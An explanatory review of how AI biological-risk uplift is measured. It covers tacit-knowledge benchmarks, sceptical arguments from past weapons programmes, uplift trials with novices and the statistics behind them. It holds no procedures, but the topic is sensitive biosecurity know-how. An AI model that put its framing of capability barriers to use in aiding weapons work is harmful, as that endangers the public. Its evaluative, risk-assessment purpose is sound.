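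Whichever method evaluators use, they collect only what specialists have noticed. A scientist can write a question about a problem they solved, or believe they solved. The test will miss problems they never explained and habits they don't realise matter. Interviewers can ask for more detail, but they can't ask directly about something neither side has noticed.

Peer review limits the material further. Reviewers may reject a question because its answer is wrong or because the answer is correct only in the author's laboratory. Evaluators have good reason to exclude both, because they cannot fairly mark a question whose answer other competent specialists would dispute. But know-how specific to one laboratory is a large part of what people mean by tacit knowledge. The remaining questions should have answers that outsiders do not know but other experts will agree with.

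### OpenAI's two current tests

OpenAI still uses two sets of questions that it describes as testing tacit knowledge. One has 60 questions, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) presents it as a test of whether models can match experts. The other, TroubleshootingBench, is meant to test whether models can find and fix realistic errors.

The 60 questions have four answer options each, and together they cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. Some are about what OpenAI calls tacit knowledge and are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. To find an answer, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know the right people. Others are about troubleshooting and are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure themselves.

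If a phone call to an author would settle a question, the author can put the answer into words, and it is only missing from the published paper. Collins would call that concealed knowledge, which he considered the least philosophically interesting kind. The troubleshooting questions are closer to Polanyi's idea, since they test something that people normally learn by doing.

The median expert scored 57% on this set, according to OpenAI's results for o1, compared with the pooled expert baseline of 80%. In August 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 69% for GPT-4o, using the model's most common answer over ten attempts. GPT-4o had therefore passed the median expert two years before GPT-6 Astra, though it still trailed the pooled baseline.

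Astra's score of 63% on this set, or 90% after the adjustment for refusals, means that it gave 38 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and declined to answer 16 questions fully. It was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. It would have passed the 80% threshold if it had done equally well on the other 16, but if it had had to guess blindly on them, it would have scored about 70% and failed.

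TroubleshootingBench requires short written answers. Twelve independent experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score of 36.4%. Astra exceeded that threshold, scoring 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct.

The experts' low scores may mean that the questions depend on experience with a particular procedure, as OpenAI wanted. They may also mean that some descriptions leave out details an expert would need to find the error, although Astra's higher score is some evidence against that.

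The two sets can give different results. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that OpenAI released in May 2026, scored just above the 80% threshold on the 60 questions when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, but fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. The difference might be due to the content of the questions, the presence of answer options or the treatment of refusals. It is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of tacit knowledge in general.

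OpenAI believes that models may have saturated the 60-question set and may be close to saturating TroubleshootingBench, and it is considering retiring both tests.

### Whether written know-how is still tacit

Tacit knowledge is hard to test in writing, because a test maker who can mark an answer right or wrong has already put that answer into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about a RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, says that tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once people can express it in words.

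Brent and McKelvey largely accept this. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people use in a technical project but cannot easily articulate, and they propose breaking it into separate capabilities that people can describe. A model might then give advice on each one. This is convenient for evaluators because each capability can have its own test. Polanyi would probably have objected that a list of the parts leaves out how to combine them. He made the same point about studies of movement, which can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill but cannot give a learner the knack of coordinating them.

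The usual answer is that written tests reach weak tacit knowledge, which specialists could have written down but left out of their papers and passed on in conversation. A written question can therefore capture it without contradiction. For measuring uplift, it may only matter that the knowledge was left out, because a novice who can't find a piece of advice is no better off if an expert could easily have written it down.

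This reply is sound, but it limits what the tests can show. If the answer is merely unwritten, the test differs from other search-proof tests mainly in where its questions come from. A high score then shows that a model can supply advice that people would otherwise have to get from a specialist. It is not evidence about somatic knowledge, and it covers only the part of communal knowledge that fits into a single answer. "Unpublished practical knowledge" would be a more accurate name for what these tests measure.

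Some critics dislike the looser use of the word for this reason. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) use "tacit knowledge" to mean know-how that people gain through experience and cannot readily pick up from a journal article. They reviewed policy writing on synthetic biology and found that it seldom mentioned tacit knowledge, and that the meaning had often shifted when it did. For example, a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention treated tacit knowledge as something that online communities could help to transfer.

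Because language models learn largely from text and images, a model's right answer also suggests that someone had recorded the know-how or that the model could work it out from what people had recorded. The record need not be public, as OpenAI's training data include material from its own human trainers and researchers. But a model is unlikely to have know-how that nobody has ever expressed and that does not follow from anything people have expressed.

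Tacit knowledge is easier to test with an answer key when the questions ask for a judgement. A radiologist may see that a scan is abnormal without being able to explain how. The key can record the answer "abnormal" even though the ability to see it remains tacit. This works best for image questions, because in a purely written scenario the question writer has already picked out and described the relevant signs, which is often the part that takes years to learn.

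What counts as weak tacit knowledge also changes over time. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, and Nature mentions a journal that asks scientists to film their techniques. Collins observed that scientific advances have the same effect, because people come to understand why a habit works and can then explain it. A specialist who writes a test question does this on a small scale, making know-how explicit for everyone who can see the question and its answer. If the test stops being private, that know-how becomes explicit for others too.

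## The objection that written tests miss the main obstacles

Written tests measure what a model knows and how good its advice is. Several researchers who study past biological weapons programmes doubt that a lack of information held those programmes back. They argue that the main difficulty was building up, organising and keeping practical skill. If they are right, a model could get top marks on a search-proof test and still bring a would-be attacker little closer to success.

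### Lessons from weapons programmes

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, social scientists at American universities, are prominent advocates of this view. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, speaking to managers and administrators as well as scientists and technicians. She describes it in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. She concluded that the main barrier was know-how specific to weapons work, and that even accomplished civilian scientists needed years to learn it from experienced colleagues.

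*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet institute that could not reproduce another institute's work despite having its full written documentation. The staff made progress only after the original scientists came to work alongside them, and still needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site. Collins's sapphire story is similar, though on a much smaller scale. The Glasgow physicists had the Russian papers but succeeded only after a Moscow colleague had spent time with them.

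The argument concerns organisation as well as individual skill. Marris and colleagues, summarising research by Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, write that each stage of a programme needed its own experts and division of labour, and that the people at one stage had to cooperate with those at the next. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some know-how is shared by a group or lies in an organisation's habits. Secrecy protects covert programmes but also makes it harder for their members to learn from each other.

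Know-how can also fade, whereas a document keeps its contents for decades. A team that breaks up tends to lose what its members knew only collectively. Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) considers what happened to Soviet weapons scientists' expertise after the Soviet Union collapsed, and calls for ways to measure how it erodes over time.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the widespread belief that biological weapons are easy to make on an analogy with nuclear weapons. Essential nuclear materials are scarce, so analysts sensibly ask who can get them. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses, so analysts who asked the same question concluded that almost anyone could succeed. Former weapons scientists sometimes told her the same thing at first. When she asked them to talk through the whole process, they kept adding things a group would need to know, and became much less sure.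 This suggests that an expert's quick judgement of difficulty is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the second answer was right, because going through every step probably makes difficulties come to mind.

Marris and colleagues suspect that institutions also have reasons to overlook tacit knowledge. Promoters of synthetic biology promise to make biology easier to engineer, which sounds less convincing if success still depends on craft skill. As evidence of neglect, Marris and colleagues compare two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker. By 2014, his 2006 article, which did not mention tacit knowledge, had been cited 96 times, while a 2011 article that discussed it in depth had been cited five times. The older article had more time to be noticed, but it was also cited more often per year, roughly 12 times compared with fewer than two. Other differences between the articles could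 explain the gap.

The historical evidence is limited to a handful of programmes, most run by states with large ambitions and all predating language models. A small group might aim lower, though it would also have fewer people and less money. Marris and colleagues report that studies of non-state groups describe serious practical difficulties too. But none of these cases shows that good advice would have been useless. In the Soviet episode, help from the right experts got the work moving. It is still unclear how much of that help a model could provide through a screen.

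### One link in a chain

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main complaint about current assessments is that they look at a single early stage and draw conclusions about the whole process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related point in terms of probability. Suppose a project has *n* steps, and *pᵢ* is the chance of completing step *i* once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing everything is

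*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*,

which can never be larger than the smallest of the *pᵢ*. Large gains at an easy step may therefore leave the overall chance very low.

In a hypothetical project with three steps, whose chances of success are 20%, 50% and 1%, the overall chance of success is 0.1%. If a model raised the first step's chance to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 0.4%, and even perfect help with the first two steps could not raise it above 1%. A sceptic would point out that 0.4% is still tiny, and someone more worried would reply that it is four times the original chance. Both are right, but the example assumes that the model gives no help with the hardest step, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

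In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn this complaint into a broader criticism of the research. They argue that showing a model increases risk requires both a sound threat model, meaning a specific account of how using the model would lead to harm, and a rigorous way to test that account. They reviewed the public evidence and found both lacking.

The review found four studies on whether language models help people gather information and plan. One had small groups of students use chatbots but didn't compare them with people using the web. RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, with 45 and 100 participants, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail to tell whether the difference was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific worked on three of the four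 studies.

Peppin and colleagues concluded from this that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with having internet access. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If a trial had 50 people in each group and half of the control group succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have to be about 20 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. Such a trial would usually miss a real gain of 10 points.

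The conclusion also dates from an earlier generation of models, since the paper first appeared in December 2024 and discusses studies of systems such as GPT-4. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that by April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high" level of risk. A developer's revised assessment is not a rigorous study, though, and the paper's criticism of the methods holds up better than its conclusion about the models. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at any later step. They also noticed that the newer AI safety literature and the established literature on managing biological risks rarely cite each other.

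They recommend working with specialists in biology and risk management to analyse the whole chain, instead of only testing what models know. They also recommend focusing less on general-purpose models and more on those built for biology.

Evaluators have partly responded to the demand for explicit threat models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests, includes sample wording that developers can adapt. In the sample, specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for a novice, so expert-level advice about them would be worrying. The sample then explains why a particular test is a reasonable proxy for such advice. Readers can now see each step of the reasoning, including the assumption that good advice about a technique would get a novice past the barrier, which sceptics reject and researchers still need to test.

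Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also acknowledges that its tests of knowledge and experimental design do not cover every ability that could matter in real-world use.

### Access to facilities

A model cannot supply a laboratory. Ho and Berg cite virology experts who say the necessary facilities are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Existing evaluations barely address this obstacle. Anthropic's written trial may have covered some planning for access, but planning how to get a laboratory is very different from getting one.

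This is a good objection to treating a test score as an estimate of overall risk, but a less convincing criticism of the tests themselves. If a person without a laboratory would lack one with or without the model, we learn little about what the model adds from their access to facilities. Evaluators could estimate that barrier separately and combine it with the test results, roughly as a whole-chain analysis would.

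Ho and Berg note that those who worry about AI answer this objection by pointing out that some people already have access to the materials. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have both the relevant skills and this access. They present the figure as a limit on the risk, though a reader could equally consider 30,000 a lot. Many of those people would gain little from a model that brings novices up to their level. A model changes the outcome only for someone who would succeed with it and fail without it, and that group could be much smaller or larger than 30,000.

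Marris and colleagues raise another problem with concentrating on outsiders. Investigators attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, one of the few cases of bioterrorism, to a professional biologist who worked for the Department of Defense. Tests of how much a model helps novices show almost nothing about how much it would help such an expert.

### Replies to the sceptics

Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss somatic tacit knowledge (physical skill), but they think sceptics may exaggerate its importance. In their reading, virologists who discuss these risks treat physical skill as one of several obstacles, and not the central one. Ho and Berg also point out that much tacit knowledge isn't physical. Anyone who thought that tacit knowledge in general would hold novices back should therefore be more concerned when models do well on questions about it, even if the models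 have no physical skill.

That reply is effective against anyone who cites "tacit knowledge" as a general reason not to worry. It is less effective against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that analysts define the term too narrowly, as tips that people could put into words. She would expect models to do well on such tips but would still say that teams, organisations and physical skill remain out of reach.

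Jia and colleagues, scientists at SecureBio, make a different case against the general argument in an essay published in October 2026. They argue that the label "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that are easy to learn with skills that are very hard to learn, so people picture one high barrier instead of many obstacles of different heights. They accept that some of these obstacles are high, but conclude that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard.

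The distinction is useful, and sceptics should say which kind of know-how they mean. Its implications for AI are less obvious, and Jia and colleagues leave them for a later essay. If a skill is easy to learn without a model, a model can't add much by teaching it. But an easier practical step could make a model's help with other steps more valuable, as the chain calculation shows. Suppose the hardest step in the invented project had a 10% chance of success instead of 1%. The same improvement in the first step would then raise the overall chance from 1% to 4%, a gain of 3 percentage points instead of 0.3. So the essay gives a reason to worry more about the overall risk, and possibly about the model's contribution, but it doesn't show that AI teaches practical skills.

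Communications technology may also have partly eroded the tacit-knowledge barrier, as Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*. The University of Cambridge's more recent *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode it further, even if AI's effect is not transformative.

Although Revill and Jefferson can be cited against the sceptics, they conclude that neglecting tacit knowledge weakens our understanding of the difficulties in weapons programmes and can distort perceptions of the threat. Marris and colleagues, including Jefferson, likewise grant that people can make some weak tacit knowledge explicit, but deny that kits and online resources can replace what people learn through trial and error or from a master. The erosion argument therefore supports the claim that tacit knowledge is becoming less of a barrier,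 but does not establish by how much.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They also argue that models can already put into words much of what a motivated person needs.

### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how much know-how an attacker would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on organised programmes that needed many kinds of expertise, whereas Jia and colleagues ask what a person with no laboratory experience would have to learn. Both could be right about the cases they consider. A written test can't show which case is more relevant, because that depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

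Researchers also disagree about whether advice can replace practice. Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models and open-source biological tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". By contrast, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, not reading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions. According to George Mason University's 2024 summary of her work, technologies such as AI also require new expertise to solve the problems they introduce.

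Some of this objection depends on treating AI as a better library, but unlike a library, a model can answer follow-up questions and look at a picture when an experiment goes wrong. On Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that any technology could capture the judgement of an experienced eye. Recent models' scores on virology questions, some of which include images, make the strongest version of that claim hard to maintain. But recognising a problem in a picture someone else chose still falls far short of teaching a beginner to do the work. Advice might also shorten practice without replacing it, and the importance of that would depend on whether it cut years to months or saved only a few days.

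The interviewer suggested that her evidence might show only that new technology takes a long time to have an effect. She replied that she could not say AI would never contribute to a weapon, and that assessments should consider the user and the setting as well as the tool. She also wanted analysts to estimate how much a technology helps, instead of assuming that it either has no effect or changes everything. Uplift trials try to do something similar. In Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, novices with and without AI showed no statistically significant difference in completing the full series of procedures, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. That partly supports the sceptics, at least for the models of that time. *BioTIER* (2026) interprets the findings of uplift studies as a sign of a gap between benchmark knowledge and laboratory ability, but also as a hint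 that AI could provide some uplift. It considers such studies too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which, while the evidence is incomplete, puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI increases the risk. But they also say that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible". Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but considers that possibility distant.

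In 2025, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the danger, rather than waiting for proof of it. Ho and Berg largely agreed with that decision, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. They suspect the sceptics' standard of evidence may be too high, since practical tests are hard to run reliably and often.

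These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Peppin and colleagues are asking what researchers have shown, while Anthropic had to decide what to do before anyone had shown much. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution with few drawbacks, even though it is a poor reason to expect a catastrophe. The size of those drawbacks therefore matters, and sceptics think people underestimate them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that rules based on worst cases can obstruct beneficial research and divert effort from measures she considers more effective, such as export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

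She proposes that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who use AI in their experiments, to see where it helps and where it fails. This would produce better evidence about real laboratory work than another set of written questions. But working scientists can often spot a bad answer, so their experience would be a poor guide to how a novice would do with the same advice.

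## Whether people with AI help do better on written and computer tasks

A model's good advice helps only people who ask for it, understand it and act on it. Uplift trials that use written or computer tasks test whether people can do this. The first trials found no clear benefit from AI, but a 2026 trial found a large one.

### The 2024 studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise using models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the web, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

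Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack. But with only 12 teams, the difference would have had to be about one point to be statistically significant. The result is therefore compatible with AI modestly helping or hindering the teams.

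The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its access to AI. Scores among the eight AI teams ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. RAND also added three teams with different backgrounds, all of which had AI. The two that knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last of the 15 teams. The third, a team of language-model specialists, came first, though fewer experts scored its plan and it skipped a review stage that had lowered the other teams' scores. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web.

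OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the web, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Each person attempted five research tasks, which took about 20 to 30 minutes each, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

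With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. The experts had a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the public version, so this difference doesn't show that experts benefit more.

Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. If someone runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers that chance by dividing the 5% by the number of tests but also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only test. It also noted that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm.

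Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to the correction. Walsh adds that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. Despite these problems, the two studies are decent evidence against a very large benefit from the models of 2023.

### A larger gain in 2026

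Zhang and colleagues gave people harder problems, more time and newer models. The ten participants from non-technical fields answered 206 questions in six sets, with 90 minutes to six hours for each set. The 47 with technical backgrounds did two sets of longer computer tasks, with time limits of five and 13 hours. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

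The main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is easy to misread because the interval given with it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A novice who gets 5% of answers right has odds of about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. This is close to the paper's adjusted estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, but they still got more than four-fifths of their answers wrong. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

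Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the web without AI, and novices with AI outscored these experts on three. On a test about working with human pathogens, for instance, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the fourth, a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

These comparisons favour the novices, who had at least 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time probably mattered, because the scores of novices with AI kept rising on most task sets as they worked, while the web-only group's scores hardly changed. Experts might also have scored higher with the same amount of time, or with AI. The trial shows that AI can raise a novice's test score to an expert's under these conditions, but not that it gives the novice an expert's overall ability.

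People with AI were also more confident, and both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 45% with AI and 35% without it. Outside a test, someone who acted on a confident but wrong answer might not discover the mistake until much later, if at all.

### When the model does better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had access to AI.

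| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts with the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

On the molecular biology test, novices would have roughly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices relied on the models too little. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check what it told them, and about half were unsure what to make of differences between models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also divided their questions among many models, some weaker than others.

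A novice who checks a model's answers can end up doing worse than the model alone. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time, the novice is right 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A novice who always knew which answer to trust would score 52.5%, only 2.5 points above the model. One who chose between the two answers by tossing a coin would score 27.5%, which is 22.5 points below it.

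People can add more to an AI's answers when they know more about the subject. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. By the same arithmetic, someone who always chose the better of their own answer and GPT-4o's could have got about 87% right, so these people had much more to contribute than the biology novices did.

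Choosing between answers cannot explain all of that gain, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Conversation with the AI may have helped. In a second dataset that Riedl and Weidmann examined, people received fixed AI advice and could not ask questions, and they did worse than people working alone on every question where the advice was wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam provides only weak evidence of a similar case in biology. Novices with AI clearly beat the models there, but the set had only 18 questions, so one more correct answer would have changed the score by over five points. It was also one of the two sets whose questions participants had found online.

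These results make it risky to predict people's performance from a model's score. *ChatBench* (2025), the study that collected the data on the 667 people, reports that GPT-4o led a much weaker model by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only five to nine points when people used them. Across questions, the models' accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.26 with how much people improved, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. A new model could therefore gain 20 points on a biology benchmark but improve its users' scores by much less, or help them on different questions.

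An uplift result depends on the users as well as the model. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. If people get better at using AI, uplift could grow without any change in the models. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to the most a novice could achieve.

A model's score alone can overstate how useful the model is in practice, because a novice may leave out details that a benchmark question would include.

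### Weaknesses of the trial

Ten people answered all the questions outside the computer tasks. Alternating between the two conditions largely evened out differences in their general ability, but not in how well they used AI, so one or two especially good or bad AI users could noticeably change the average. Some participants in the trial had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices. The computer tasks had more participants overall, but only about 15 per task, split between the two conditions.

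Participants also knew whether they had AI. Those without it may have expected to fail and given up sooner, which the rules allowed if they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. Most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist with hard questions. Because getting an answer takes less effort with AI, low motivation could have made the difference between the conditions look larger than it would be among determined people. Zhang and colleagues also cannot rule out secret use of AI in the web-only condition, which would have made the difference look smaller.

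Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The age of the models matters more, because the best ones have improved greatly on the virology questions since mid-2025. A novice using today's models would probably do better, but not necessarily by as much as the models have improved.

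The leaked questions could have reduced the apparent benefit of AI, because people with only the web could find them too, or increased it, if a model had memorised the answers in training. Since the leak affected two of the eight task sets, it cannot explain the large gains on SecureBio's private virology questions.

### From answers to plans

People who can answer separate questions well may still not be able to write a good plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested planning on a much larger scale than the 2024 studies. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 139 were in the biological part of the study. One group had only the web, another had a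 model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help on a second day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues set the standard for material uplift in advance. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. The biological plans did not meet this standard, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of cases.

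This is better evidence of a limited benefit than either 2024 study provides, but the standard for material uplift was strict. If each of the two comparisons independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A gain below 10% of the scale would also fail, however certain it was. The revision test was biased toward finding uplift, because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day. That bias makes the lack of material uplift in biology somewhat more convincing.

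The findings don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because the trials used different models, tasks and scoring. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies.

Developers still run much smaller planning trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which ten novices had access to a pre-release version of Beam and ten others had access to a competing model, Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. With groups of ten, even if everyone in one group scored zero, five people in the other would have to score above zero for the difference to be statistically significant. Because the trial compared two models with each other, it provides little evidence of how much either one adds to a web search.

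Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the graders could only estimate whether they would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial that tested 153 novices on laboratory work rather than computer tasks.

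## Whether AI help carries over to laboratory work

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting standard tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use only the web, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Very few people in either group finished the main sequence of tasks, and the group with AI did no better. Researchers still disagree about how much this shows, partly because so few people finished and the models often gave bad advice.

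### How the trial worked

For the study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Active Site recruited Boston-area adults with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the web group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment.

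The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received a goal but no instructions for each of five tasks, and they could try as often as they liked. They worked alone, without email or messaging. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools for the web group, though four people later admitted to using them occasionally. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

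Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three. This kept them from later presenting the most impressive of the trial's many comparisons as the main result.

Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The researchers changed some of the pass marks after the trial had started, including one after it had ended. They made that last change before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have used it to favour either group.

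### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse on this measure, with a risk ratio of 0.79.

However, the ratio is very uncertain because so few people finished. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the web group's true success rate was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%, so AI might have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

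The researchers also report a *p*-value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial therefore found no evidence of a benefit on its main measure, though this does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect.

### Statistical power

A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Power depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect, and how often people succeed. A 150-person trial with nine successes provides much less information than one of the same size with 50 successes.

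When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed, based on pilot work, that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would then give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The assumed success rate for the web group was close for one core task (53%, against an actual 55%), but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. Active Site had assumed that 58.5% and 42% of the web group would complete them, but only 18% and 12% did.

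At the web group's actual success rate of 6.6% (5 of 76), the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12% and 17% in the AI group. So if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 12%, a trial like this would still have found no significant difference almost two times out of three. The AI group would have needed 13 successes, against the web group's five, for the difference to be significant.

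This is why "no significant difference" should not be read as "no effect", though low power is not evidence that AI helped either. Power describes what a trial could have detected. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible. Here the interval still includes a doubling, though towards its upper end. If the web group's true rate was 6.6% and AI raised it to 12%, the AI group would have had four or fewer finishers only about 3% of the time. The web group's true rate is uncertain, so the interval is wider than this calculation suggests. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect its designers planned for, but weak evidence about a modest one.

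### Signs of help along the way

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also gives the results for each task. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was on a core task that 69% of people with AI completed, compared with 55% of people without it. On another core task, the AI group did slightly worse, with a success rate of 16% compared with 18% for the group without AI.

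None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the biggest came close (*p* = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, with success rates of 80% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out of an AI group may differ from those who drop out of a web group, and excluding them can undo the balance that random assignment created. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its 2024 study would have required a *p*-value below 0.0125.

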